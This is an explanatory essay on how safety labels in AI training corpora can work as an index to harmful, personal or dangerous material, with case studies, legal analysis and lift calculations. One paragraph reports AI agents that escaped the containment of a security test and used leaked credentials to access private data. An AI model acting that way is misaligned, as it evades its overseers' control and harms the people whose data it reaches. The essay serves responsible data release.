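# When labeling harmful content in a dataset concentrates the hazard: how to release safety-annotated training data

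## What safety labels are and how they can work as an index

A training corpus is a large collection of documents, or of links to images, that an AI model learns from. Most of the text in public corpora comes from the web. A nonprofit called Common Crawl copies web pages in bulk, and other groups clean the copies and publish the result. Google made the corpus C4 this way, and the AI company Hugging Face made FineWeb. Some toxic pages remain after cleaning. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify a million pages from each of these sources. It labeled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages as toxic. The paper defines toxic text as text that promotes a harm or carries it out, so a news report about a riot doesn't count.

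A safety label is a mark or score that flags an item, or part of one, as containing personal, toxic, illegal or dangerous content. Developers use labels to filter a corpus before training. Some keep the flagged text and train on it with a tag, so the model learns to distinguish it from other text. Auditors use labels to find out what a corpus contains, and people who build moderation tools need labeled examples to train their classifiers.

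All these jobs require picking out the harmful items without reading everything else. Someone who wants the harmful items for their own sake has the same need. An index is anything that lets a reader go straight to items of one kind, so a safety label that works well is an index of harmful material, whether or not its makers intended it.

### The forms a label takes

Take a corpus of four invented documents, with invented labels of the four common forms.

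| Document | Harm score (0 to 1) | Category | Marked span | Web domain flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bread recipe | 0.01 | none | none | no |
| B. Club newsletter with a member's phone number | 0.30 | personal data | characters 212 to 223 | no |
| C. News report on a riot | 0.35 | violence | none | no |
| D. Abusive forum post | 0.97 | hate | characters 1 to 340 | yes |

A developer who wants a clean corpus can keep the rows that score under 0.5, which removes D. A reader who wants abuse can use the same threshold to retrieve only D. Someone collecting phone numbers can ignore the scores and read just twelve characters of B.

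Real releases carry all of these kinds of label, and scores and categories often appear together. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rate documents on 18 properties, including a five-level safety rating and a yes-or-no mark for personal information, and published over three billion of the resulting annotations. Labeling is now fast enough for releases of this size. In one run, their largest model annotated about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours on 3,936 graphics processors. They note that users can combine the properties, for example to select documents with deep reasoning and no personal information, but users can just as easily select the documents that do contain personal information.

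Marked spans are more exact. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes HPLT v2, a web corpus in 193 languages that stores the character positions of any personal information a detection tool found. Apart from encoding fixes, the cleaning leaves each document's text unchanged, so the positions point to personal data that is still there. FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor, instead replaces email addresses with a placeholder, which shows where an address was without revealing it. An audit of its Slovak portion, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), found placeholders in 3.74% of the sampled documents and a surviving address in 0.009%. The auditors chose not to republish the surviving addresses.

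A flag on a web domain covers the whole site. For the cleaned version of HPLT v2, Burchell and colleagues dropped every page whose address matched a public blocklist (a list of terms or addresses used to flag or exclude content) of adult sites. Domain flags are crude because they also catch a site's harmless pages, but a list of sites is short and works on any corpus and on the live web.

Where the labels are stored also matters. They can be inside the data, as a field next to the text or a tag within it, in which case every copy of the corpus includes them. They can also be in a separate file keyed to document identifiers, which the publisher can release, restrict or withhold while the corpus stays public. Keeping them separate gives no protection once the file is public. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a set of region and culture labels unrelated to safety, omits the source text, but anyone can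 join the labels to the original corpora by identifier. Safety labels released in that format would index the corpus about as well as a column inside it would, since anyone can download the text.

### Why developers make them: Safety Pretraining

A developer might therefore prefer to delete the harmful text and publish no labels. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case against doing so. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from the corpus. The paper's premise is that safety measures applied afterwards suppress what the model learned in pretraining without removing it, so developers should intervene in the corpus.

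The team had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score a sample of FineWeb from 0 (suitable for anyone) to 5 (hate speech, instructions for illegal acts, personal information disclosed without consent) and give a brief reason for each score. They trained a small classifier on such scores, ran a larger language model alongside it with the same scoring instructions, and took the higher of the two scores for each document. They wanted high recall, meaning that the label would catch a large share of the harmful items. The pair caught 95% of the held-out documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, while a profanity checker caught 3%. If only scores of 3 and above count as harmful, the pair's recall drops to 75%.

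High recall brings false alarms. The pair flags many documents that deserve a 0, and one of the models the team tried gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A developer who filters with such labels loses some good text, which is tolerable when the corpus runs to hundreds of billions of words. Someone who uses them to find harmful text has to sort through the false alarms. Labels tuned for filtering therefore still work as an index, but somewhat less well than they could.

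Each document's score then determined how it was used. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 as podcast scripts, classroom lessons and similar formats that keep the facts and explain what is wrong or dangerous in the original. Text with a score of 4 or 5 became source material for dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and for short essays on why the request was wrong. Finally, Maini and colleagues added harm tags by inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, at about 5% of positions, and never in safe ones. When the trained model writes, a search procedure estimates how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation and discards the half with the highest likelihood.

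They tested the models after ordinary safety tuning and a further round of training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety tuning. A model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.3% for a model with every intervention. Training only on text with a score of 0 raised the rate above the standard model's, to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text brought it down to 33.6%, the refusals to 25.1% and the essays to 23.0%. They suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is a conjecture, and the experiment used only one small size of model (1.7 billion parameters). But if it holds up, developers have a safety reason to keep harmful material and know precisely where it is.

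*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) extends the idea by testing the same rewriting, refusals and annotations at different points in the training run. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts short written reflections on safety, rather than just tags, into the corpus at regular intervals.

A tagged corpus is the extreme case of a label stored inside the data. Because the tag occurs only in flagged text, searching for it would turn up every flagged passage. In October 2025 the project page of Maini and colleagues offered the classifier, the refusal dialogues and the essays for download, but listed no tagged corpus. Some annotated examples are also public. Locus Lab's *safety_data* holds four files named after the sources of the classifier's training text, three of which are collections of toxic material. The classifier is arguably the larger release, because it can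 score new text, whereas a file of scores covers only one corpus.

The team also proposed that every new dataset come with a Data Safety Report Card. The card shows how a sample of the data is distributed across the scores from 0 to 5, and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories occur per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It reports prevalence, meaning the share of the corpus that is harmful, but not where the harmful text is, which makes it the least index-like of the labels here. However, the paper prints the full list of phrases behind the counts, which someone could use to search the corpus, though most are generic enough that anyone could have written them. As of October 2025, the project page still marked the cards as forthcoming.

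### SafeC4

The paper that counted toxic pages in C4 also led to a public dataset that includes both the text and its labels. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to avoid a familiar failure of filters, which remove pages on suicide prevention along with pages that encourage suicide. They rate each page Safe, Topical or Toxic in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Topical covers news, scholarship and advice on the subject.

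They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, another OpenAI model, to apply the scheme, and checked its answers against 491 pages that two experts had labeled by hand. Its precision on toxic pages, the share of flagged pages that are harmful, was 0.87, and its recall was 0.79. The model then labeled three million pages, and the team used about 253,000 of them to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that takes little compute to run on a whole corpus.

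Mendu published HarmFormer's scores on Hugging Face in the dataset *SafeC4*, under the account name themendu. The dataset contains the text, web address and date of each C4 page it covers, along with fifteen probabilities, one for each pairing of category and level. Hugging Face listed 60.8 million rows in June 2026, and Mendu promises in the documentation to provide scores for all of C4.

That documentation includes a few lines of sample code that load the data and collect the pages whose Toxic score in one category is above 0.7. A comment in the code describes this as removing those pages, but the filter keeps them, so the output is the harmful pages, stored in a variable whose name describes them correctly. This looks like an innocent slip in an example meant to help people build safer models. It also clearly shows how safety labels can work as an index, because removing the harmful pages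 and retrieving them differ here only in the direction of an inequality sign.

The middle level, Topical, makes the labels a better index because it separates pages that discuss harmful subjects from pages that are themselves harmful. Mendu and colleagues found that 6.8% of pages in C4 were Topical and 2.1% were Toxic. For hate and violence, 2.8% were Topical and 0.3% were Toxic, so a reader who found every page on that subject by keyword would get about nine pages of reporting and analysis for each page of actual hate. The Toxic score is meant to remove those nine. The team drew the distinction to keep blunt filters from removing useful text, but I see no way to draw it that helps people filter out harmful pages without also helping people find them.

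SafeC4 proves only that scores stored beside the text work as an index and that using them takes no special skill. It doesn't prove that the release made anyone less safe. Every page was already in C4, HarmFormer is itself available for download, and the dataset's record contains no evidence of misuse. The scores are also more reliable for some kinds of harm than for others. On the team's test set, HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88 for toxic sexual content, but only 0.59 and 0.44 for hate and violence. Those figures measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni's labels, not with human experts, and they come from a sample in which the team had deliberately reduced the number of safe pages. Safe pages dominate C4 as a whole, so a larger share of the flags there will be false. How much the scores shorten a search depends on lift, which is precision divided by prevalence.

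### Information hazards and disclosure control

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual vocabulary for this kind of problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Two types matter most for labels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard comes from pointing out especially potent ideas or data, and it can exist even when they are already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, Bostrom argues, "an adversary faces a vast search task", and anything that narrows the search helps them.

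A private phone number or a set of dangerous instructions in a corpus can be a data hazard by itself, and labeling it adds an attention hazard. With SafeC4, almost all of the added risk is attention hazard, because the text was already public and a machine produced the scores. Labels made by a specialist can start to resemble a data hazard too. If an expert marks one set of instructions as workable and another as nonsense, a lay reader can learn from the labels which instructions work, which the text alone did not reveal.

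Bostrom's examples come largely from weapons and military research, and he sets aside how common or serious each hazard is. His typology is therefore useful for identifying the risk in a labeled corpus but not for estimating its size. He also gives a warning relevant to any remedy: clumsy attempts at concealment often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the hidden thing is valuable.

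Statistical offices have lived with a similar problem for decades. A census is useful because it is detailed, and the details can expose the people in it. Disclosure control is the name for the methods these offices use to publish useful data without exposing anyone. The fit with training data is imperfect. An office usually holds the only copy of its raw records, whereas the publisher of a labeled corpus is often annotating text that anyone can download, and controls little besides the labels. The main methods carry over all the same:

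- Suppression means withholding records, values or labels from a release.
- Coarsening means publishing broader values than the publisher holds, such as an age band for an age, or a single "sensitive" flag for fifteen probabilities.
- Adding noise means changing some values at random, so that a reader can't rely on any single one.
- A decoy is a harmless item that the publisher removes or flags together with harmful ones so that they don't stand out.
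- Synthetic replacement puts an invented value or text of the same type in place of the real one.
- Tiered access gives different users different versions of the data, under conditions that tighten with the risk.
- A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved users analyze data that they cannot take away.

Suppression is vulnerable to differencing, in which someone compares two releases to learn what the publisher removed or changed. HPLT v2 is open to this because Burchell and colleagues publish the corpus both before and after cleaning. The comparison reveals little, however, because the cleaning also removed short pages, low-quality pages and pages whose owners forbid crawling, so the adult pages are mixed in with many harmless ones. The stakes were far higher when the maintainers of LAION-5B, a dataset of image links, had to remove links to child sexual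 abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries.

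## Listing what each label reveals

One dataset can contain both links to illegal images and rude forum posts, which need different handling. Before choosing among disclosure control methods, a releaser therefore needs to list the labels and record what each one points to, how precisely it does so, whether the underlying item is still public, who could misuse the label, and who would be harmed.

Each value of a label should get its own row. In the corpus of four invented documents above, the category column covers a club member's phone number, a news report on a riot and an abusive post. A single row called "category" would have to describe all three, and readers would probably overlook the phone number.

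Some labels are easy to overlook because nobody intended them as labels. For example, the file names in Locus Lab's *safety_data* mark every text from a toxic collection, whether or not the text was scored. Labeling instructions, lists of search phrases and trained classifiers belong in the inventory too.

Labels can also reveal more in combination. A tag for a small region might match thousands of pages, and a tag for personal information thousands more, but the pages with both may concern a few dozen people. With 18 properties per document, as in propella-1, there are far too many combinations to list. It is more practical to test the pairs that include a personal or dangerous category and count the items that have both labels.

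A flagged item may no longer be public. People delete posts and sites close, but a corpus keeps the text as it was on the day of the crawl. If the live page is gone, the label leads to a copy that a web search may no longer find, and the person who deleted the page may believe the matter is over. For most labels, the releaser can check this by drawing a random sample of flagged pages and counting how many are still online. Suspected illegal images are an exception, because opening the links may itself be a crime.

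### Where four common labels lead

A span marked as personal data usually identifies one victim, such as the club member in the invented newsletter who would get the calls. The inventory should record the type of data because the harm depends on it. A phone number can expose someone to nuisance calls and fraud, while a home address can endanger someone who has moved to escape a violent partner. Releasers may also find personal data where they didn't expect any, as auditors of the scanned-document dataset RVL-CDIP did.

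Passwords are a special case because software can use them directly. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents got around the containment of an internal security test and reached the internet. The agents used publicly visible user names and passwords to log in to Hugging Face, where they retrieved a small amount of private information. Although no safety label played a part, the incident means that the list of possible misusers should include automated agents, which can try every password in a flagged set.

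The same paper describes a kind of harm that an inventory can easily miss. It calls a privacy harm "compositional" if every step leading to it is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing, and the outcome violates the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot that has a memory feature. The chatbot later helps with an insurance form and mentions regular hospital visits, though not the cancer, and the insurer's software raises the survivor's risk rating.

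A labeled corpus could be part of a similar chain. Someone writes on a patients' forum, one group copies the forum into a corpus, another publishes health labels keyed to document identifiers, and an employer's screening service joins the labels to the posts. Each group might review its own step and find little wrong with it. So the entry on misuse should cover what other people could join to the label, as well as what the release contains.

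Filtering for high toxicity scores mostly turns up text that is unpleasant and easy to find elsewhere. Anyone who wants abusive posts can visit the forums where they appear, and one more person reading them rarely harms anyone new. Posts that attack a private individual by name belong with the personal data instead.

But forums don't supply the large, clean, sorted set that someone would want for training a model to write abuse. For this use, the set's size, purity and detailed categories matter much more than the location of any single post. If hate labels are divided by target group, someone could build a generator aimed at one group. The harm tags of Maini and colleagues raise a related concern, because someone with the trained model could in principle use the tag to steer it toward harmful text.

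Labels for dangerous knowledge make scattered information easy to collect. Information relevant to weapons or pathogens is spread across papers, theses, manuals and forum answers, most of them of little use alone and surrounded by ordinary science. Suppose 60 of the 400,000 chemistry pages in a dataset are flagged as dangerous. A person could read those 60 in a few days, without needing the chemistry knowledge to identify them. Subcategories add more risk here than they do for toxic text, because labels that sorted the pages by project stage would come close to outlining the project.

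Few people have both the intent and the skill to misuse such a collection, but they could harm many others, most of whom would have no connection to the corpus. The club member may eventually find the phone number and ask for its removal, whereas nobody will write in on behalf of the general public, so the releaser has to consider the public without being asked.

### Illegal images and NudeNet

CSAM is illegal to possess in most countries, so a releaser has to remove flagged items before deciding whether to publish the flags, and can't inspect a sample to check whether the flags are correct. With other labels, the releaser can leave the items in place while deciding whether to publish the labels.

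Such material can also be present when no label mentions it. NudeNet, which researchers use to train nudity detectors, contains more than 700,000 images taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child sexual exploitation, reported on its review of the dataset in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Using image matching and manual review, the Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful and abusive material of minors.

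More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (Taylor, 2025) reports images of more than 120 victims, but the Centre's figure is the number of images. The Centre also counted nearly 70 sexually focused images of children who were or appeared to be pre-pubescent, and over 130 of older minors. It did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about, so the dataset may have held more.

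By these figures, roughly one NudeNet image in a thousand was of this kind. The Centre compares its finding with LAION-5B, where Stanford researchers found over a thousand such images in 2023. LAION-5B has more than five billion entries, so the known share there was thousands of times smaller. The comparison is rough, because the two searches used different methods and neither could catch everything. Still, we would expect a difference like this if collecting explicit images also collects illegal ones. A releaser with a column for legal adult content should therefore assume that some of the flagged images may be CSAM, and have a competent organization check before releasing anything.

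The website Academic Torrents had offered NudeNet for download since June 2019. After a removal notice, it stopped offering the identified images before the Centre published its findings, but the notice could not remove copies people had downloaded over the previous six years. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 works, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. People who use only the classifier don't have to store the images, which favors sharing classifiers even though they can also be used to search new collections.

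The Centre recommends that distributors work with authorities or organizations able to verify images, and give users a way to report illegal content. Its own statement is a good model for disclosing such a finding because it gives counts and describes the types of image but leaves out file names and addresses.

### Labels that add knowledge

All the labels so far mostly help people find material they could also find by reading the data themselves. A person who read the abusive post would see that it was abusive, and a person who read the newsletter would find the phone number.

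Other labels add information that the item lacked. For example, most readers can't tell from a protein's sequence how the protein behaves, so they learn something new from a label that gives a laboratory measurement of one of its properties. When that property is dangerous, the label itself is the hazard. The sequence may have been in public databases for years, in which case withholding it would achieve little.

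One way to tell a label that only points to harmful content from one that adds knowledge is to ask what it would take to restore the label if it were deleted. The label only points if a careful reader could restore it from the item alone, and it adds knowledge if restoring it would take an experiment, a private record or rare expertise. An expert's mark showing that instructions work therefore adds knowledge, even though it looks much like a topic flag. So does a mark confirming that a leaked password still opens an account.

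Removing the phone number from the newsletter makes its span label nearly harmless, because the span now points to nothing. Removing the protein sequence is less effective if the measurement is still attached to a name or database number. In that case, the releaser has to control access to the measurement too. Proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict access to biological data according to its risk, apply most naturally to this kind of data.

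A model trained on labels that add knowledge can also learn to predict those labels for items nobody has measured. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported that a toxicity predictor built to steer drug design away from harmful molecules could be reversed to steer it toward them. A releaser should therefore consider what a model could learn from all the measurements together, as well as what each one reveals about its own item.

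The boundary moves as general-purpose models improve, because once they can restore a label that used to need a specialist, that label only saves effort. A laboratory measurement is harder to replace, although good predictions may eventually come close to it. The inventory should date each judgment so that someone can revisit it.

A person's presence in a dataset can also reveal something about them. KC and colleagues point out that if a model's training data came from a hospital, learning that someone's record was in it reveals that they were a patient. The name of a source can have the same effect. A file called "addiction forum" effectively puts a health label on every identifiable author in it, even those who never wrote about addiction.

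### When a label becomes regulated data

That last example also raises a legal problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A label on a post by an identifiable author can meet that definition even if it quotes none of the post. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation.

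It is harder to decide whether data count as special when a reader has to infer the trait. The main ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and a state ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal the declarant's sexual orientation when it appears next to the declarant's own name, even though it isn't sensitive by itself.

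The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special categories of personal data. According to *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the ruling covers data "liable to disclose indirectly" traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation. Mondaq's *CJEU scope of special category personal data* describes the test as including data that become sensitive through deduction or cross-referencing.

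The ruling concerned an official register, so applying it to training data extends it, but not by much. Readers of the Lithuanian website had to draw the inference themselves, whereas a label such as "author has depression", attached to an identifiable person's post, records it explicitly. Even a less explicit label, such as "mental health, first person", could reveal the trait when read next to the author's name. KC and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems, that an inference which indirectly reveals someone's health can be special-category data. A label could therefore be regulated data even in a separate file without the original text, if someone can still connect it to the person.

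The judgment also bears on how widely to publish. The Court noted that a potentially unlimited number of people could read the declarations online, and that it had seen no evidence that Lithuanian lawmakers had examined whether a smaller audience would be enough. It also held that a shortage of staff does not justify interfering with fundamental rights. A research group's legal position will differ because it is not a state authority, but a group that posts sensitive labels openly to avoid the work of running an access system should probably expect the same two objections.

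The law is changing, but this part has held so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a leaked draft would have limited special categories to data that "directly revealed" a trait, which would have undercut the C-184/20 approach. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal. The chair of the EU's data protection board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

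The package contains a new exception for sensitive data left over in AI datasets. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, gives the reasoning. Developers who collect huge amounts of text will pick up some sensitive data they don't need, and a flat prohibition could make their work impractical. The exception would apply if developers take effective measures to avoid such data and remove any they identify. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties.

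The word "identify" matters most to someone who labels data. A label on a passage about a named person's health is good evidence that the developer has identified it, and the draft would then require the developer to remove it or keep it from others. Publishing the passage with its label would instead disclose it. Avoiding labels altogether probably wouldn't solve this, because the exception also requires measures to avoid sensitive data in the first place, and it is hard to see how a developer could take them without some form of detection.

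The draft exception would not cover a project that needs the sensitive data for its purpose. A team assembling real health disclosures to train a detector would have to rely on one of the existing exceptions, such as consent. The amendment may therefore be least useful to teams with the most precise labels.

None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and included safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations on the final wording can begin only after that.

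A separate amendment, to the EU's AI Act, received the Council's final approval in 2026. It allows processing special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That could help a team check whether a hate-speech classifier treats ethnic groups differently, but it would not by itself justify publishing the ethnic labels the team used.

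### An inventory for an invented corpus

Lantern is an invented corpus of 900,000 web pages, 40,000 image links and 2,000 protein sequences. For each text label, its releaser checked how many of 200 randomly chosen flagged pages were still online. The health tag began as an ordinary topic label for sorting forum posts, and the releaser added it to the inventory only after noticing that many users posted under their real names. Fewer than half of the sampled health posts were still online, so Lantern may be the easiest place to find the rest.

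| Label | What it points to, and how finely | Still public? | Who could misuse it | Who would suffer | Points or adds knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number span | One person's number, to the character | 130 of 200 pages | Harassers and fraudsters | The person with that number | Points |
| Health tag on forum posts | One post, often under a real name | 90 of 200 pages | Employers, insurers, acquaintances | The author | Adds knowledge where the trait takes inference; probably special-category data in the EU |
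| Toxicity score above 0.9 | One page | 180 of 200 pages | People who want abuse to read, or to train a generator | Groups and individuals the abuse targets | Points |
| Hazardous-chemistry flag | One page among 400,000 on chemistry | 120 of 200 pages | Someone with harmful intent and some training | The general public | Points |
| Chemist's note on whether instructions would work | One passage | The passage often is; the note is not | The same people, with less training | The general public | Adds knowledge |
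| Measured property of a protein | One sequence | The sequence is; the measurement is not | Skilled individuals, and anyone training a predictor | The general public | Adds knowledge |
| Suspected-CSAM flag | One image link | Unknown; the releaser opens no links and contacts a child-protection hotline | People seeking such images | The children in the images, and users who download them unknowingly | Points |
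| Labeling instructions | No single item; topics and phrases to look for | No | Anyone searching another corpus | Depends on the topic | Adds knowledge if specialists wrote them |

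## Measuring how much the labels shorten a search

An inventory shows where each label leads. A releaser also needs to know how much reading the label saves, and that takes some arithmetic.

Imagine a corpus of 100 million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.001%. Someone reading documents at random would have to read about 100,000, on average, to find each harmful one. At one document a minute, that would take more than 200 eight-hour days.

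Now suppose the publisher adds a yes-or-no safety label with a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful documents. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents it flags by mistake, is 1%, so it also flags 999,990 harmless documents. Its precision is then 900 out of 1,000,890, or about one in 1,110.

Someone who reads only flagged documents needs about 18 hours to find each harmful one. Harmful documents are about 90 times as common in the flagged set as in the whole corpus, a ratio called the lift.

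A label with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag only about 10,000 harmless documents, so one flagged document in 12 would be harmful. The lift would be about 8,300, and the reader would need 12 minutes.

### Calculating lift from the flagged share

A releaser can calculate lift without knowing the prevalence. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus, H the number that are harmful, F the number that the label flags, and T the number of flagged documents that are harmful. Then:

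lift = precision ÷ prevalence = (T/F) ÷ (H/N) = (T/H) ÷ (F/N) = recall ÷ flagged share

In the first example, the lift is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. The lift can't exceed one divided by the flagged share, because recall can't exceed 100%. The publisher can count the flagged share exactly, so it can calculate this ceiling without anyone opening a harmful document.

Recall is hard to measure when harmful items are rare. The invented label misses 100 harmful documents among some 99 million unflagged ones, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would probably contain none. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond the pale* when they searched a sample of Dolma, an open training corpus, for extremist text. They did not try to count what their method missed, and treated their total as a lower bound. Uncertainty about recall is tolerable when estimating lift, because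 halving recall only halves the lift, whereas the change in the false-positive rate above multiplied the lift by more than 90.

It is easy to put the wrong number into these formulas. For instance, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, a 2026 paper, gives a "false-positive rate" of 3.5% because 7 of 200 conversations that a language model had flagged as toxic were not. That is the share of flags that are wrong, so the precision is 96.5%. A false-positive rate usually means the share of harmless documents that are flagged. If that share were 3.5% in the invented corpus, only one in about 3,900 flagged documents would be harmful.

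### Why a better filter is a better index

A developer who filters a corpus wants high recall, to remove the harmful text, and a small flagged share, to keep the rest. Lift is recall divided by flagged share, so improving either one also makes the labels a better index to the harmful text, unless the other gets worse.

Nikolaev and Mattheis asked several language models to flag extremist documents in the same sample of 200,000, and had GPT-4o mini recheck the flags. Under the UK government's definition of extremism, GPT-4o mini confirmed 225 of the 587 documents flagged by Llama 3.3 (38% precision) and 150 of the 195 flagged by the newer Gemma 4 (77%). Because both models labeled the same sample, the unknown prevalence of extremist documents cancels out, and Gemma's flags have twice the lift of Llama's. Gemma's flags would therefore be the better index for someone searching for extremist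 documents. But they include a third fewer confirmed documents, so Gemma is arguably the worse filter for a developer who wants to remove them all.

Developers often make the opposite trade-off. Suppose the maker of the first invented label raises its recall to 99% by accepting a false-positive rate of 5%. The filter now removes more of the harmful text, but the lift falls from 90 to about 20. A label's usefulness for searching therefore depends partly on which mistakes its maker most wants to avoid. *DETER* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses a model's knowledge of a chosen topic, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Wrongly selecting a document would damage knowledge the model should keep, so the threshold favors precision, which also helps anyone using the labels to search for the topic.

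### The lift of published classifiers

Few papers report lift, but some report enough to calculate it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text relevant to weapons from a training corpus. Their first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests classifiers that judge whether an exchange with a chatbot is harmful. The table gives the classifiers' results after further training, when they were given the chatbot's full response.

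| Label | Calculation | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues | 98.2% recall ÷ 8.42% flagged share | about 12 |
| Harmful chatbot exchanges, five classifiers | 58% to 64% precision ÷ 3.6% prevalence | about 16 to 18 |
| Medical text, *DETER* | 51% recall ÷ 5% flagged share | about 10 |

The first and third rows are approximate because O'Brien and colleagues measured recall on a separate test set, and the 5% in *DETER* is a share of the corpus's tokens, not its documents.

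These lifts are much smaller than 8,300, mainly because the material is much more common than in the invented corpus. Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed one divided by the prevalence. The medical label has a precision of 94%, but judging from its figures, about 9% of the corpus is medical, so even a perfect label would have a lift of only about 11. In C4, where Mendu and colleagues found 2.1% of pages to be toxic, the maximum lift for a general toxicity label is about 48. For hate and violence, at 0.3% of pages, it is about 330. Labels for rare material can shorten a search the most, so a releaser should calculate lift separately for each category.

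A label can even have a lift below one. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares filters on web text. One quality filter removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had classified as harmful, so its recall for harmful text was about 31% and its lift about 0.7. Someone looking for harmful sentences would do slightly better searching the text this filter kept than searching the whole dataset.

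### Why test-set figures mislead

Published precision usually comes from a test set with a much higher share of harmful examples than a real corpus. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how large the resulting error can be. They tested a rule that detects economic announcements from sudden price movements, because official calendars show which detections are real. Precision was 100% on a set of candidate dates that all had a real announcement, and 91% on a set where most did. On a third set, where only one date in ten had one, precision was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% average of the first two. Calculating precision for the third set from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence gave 17.7%.

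Safety classifiers have the same problem. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites precision of 11.4% and 31.6% for two other classifiers on real user traffic, where a few percent of messages are harmful. In one of the paper's own test sets, 43.7% of the examples are harmful.

Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one set to another. For training corpora, this is a safe assumption only if the harmless documents in the two sets are similar too. O'Brien and colleagues' test set contained many ordinary biology papers, and going by the reported figures, the blocklist flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in that set. In the web corpus, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all documents.

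The error can also go the other way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examines a detector of AI-written text whose threshold gave a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text. On older web pages, which people had almost certainly written, the rate was 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. In the invented corpus, the lift would fall from 90 to about 20 at the English rate and about 3 at the bilingual rate. A releaser should therefore count flags in the corpus itself and, where legal, check a random sample of them instead of relying on the classifier's published scores.

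### Scores and combined labels

A yes-or-no flag has one lift, but a continuous score has a different lift at each threshold a reader might choose. Suppose the first invented label is a score, and its maker flags everything above 0.5. A much higher threshold might flag only 500 of the harmful documents and 1,000 harmless ones. One in three flagged documents would then be harmful, for a lift of about 33,000. The maker, who needs high recall, would have no reason to try this threshold and might never notice what share of the highest-scoring documents are harmful.

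The threshold also makes a large difference in practice. O'Brien and colleagues passed the documents flagged by their blocklist to a trained classifier. In the data for the last stage of training, the classifier flagged 4.96% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The higher threshold raises the ceiling on lift from about 20 to about 50.

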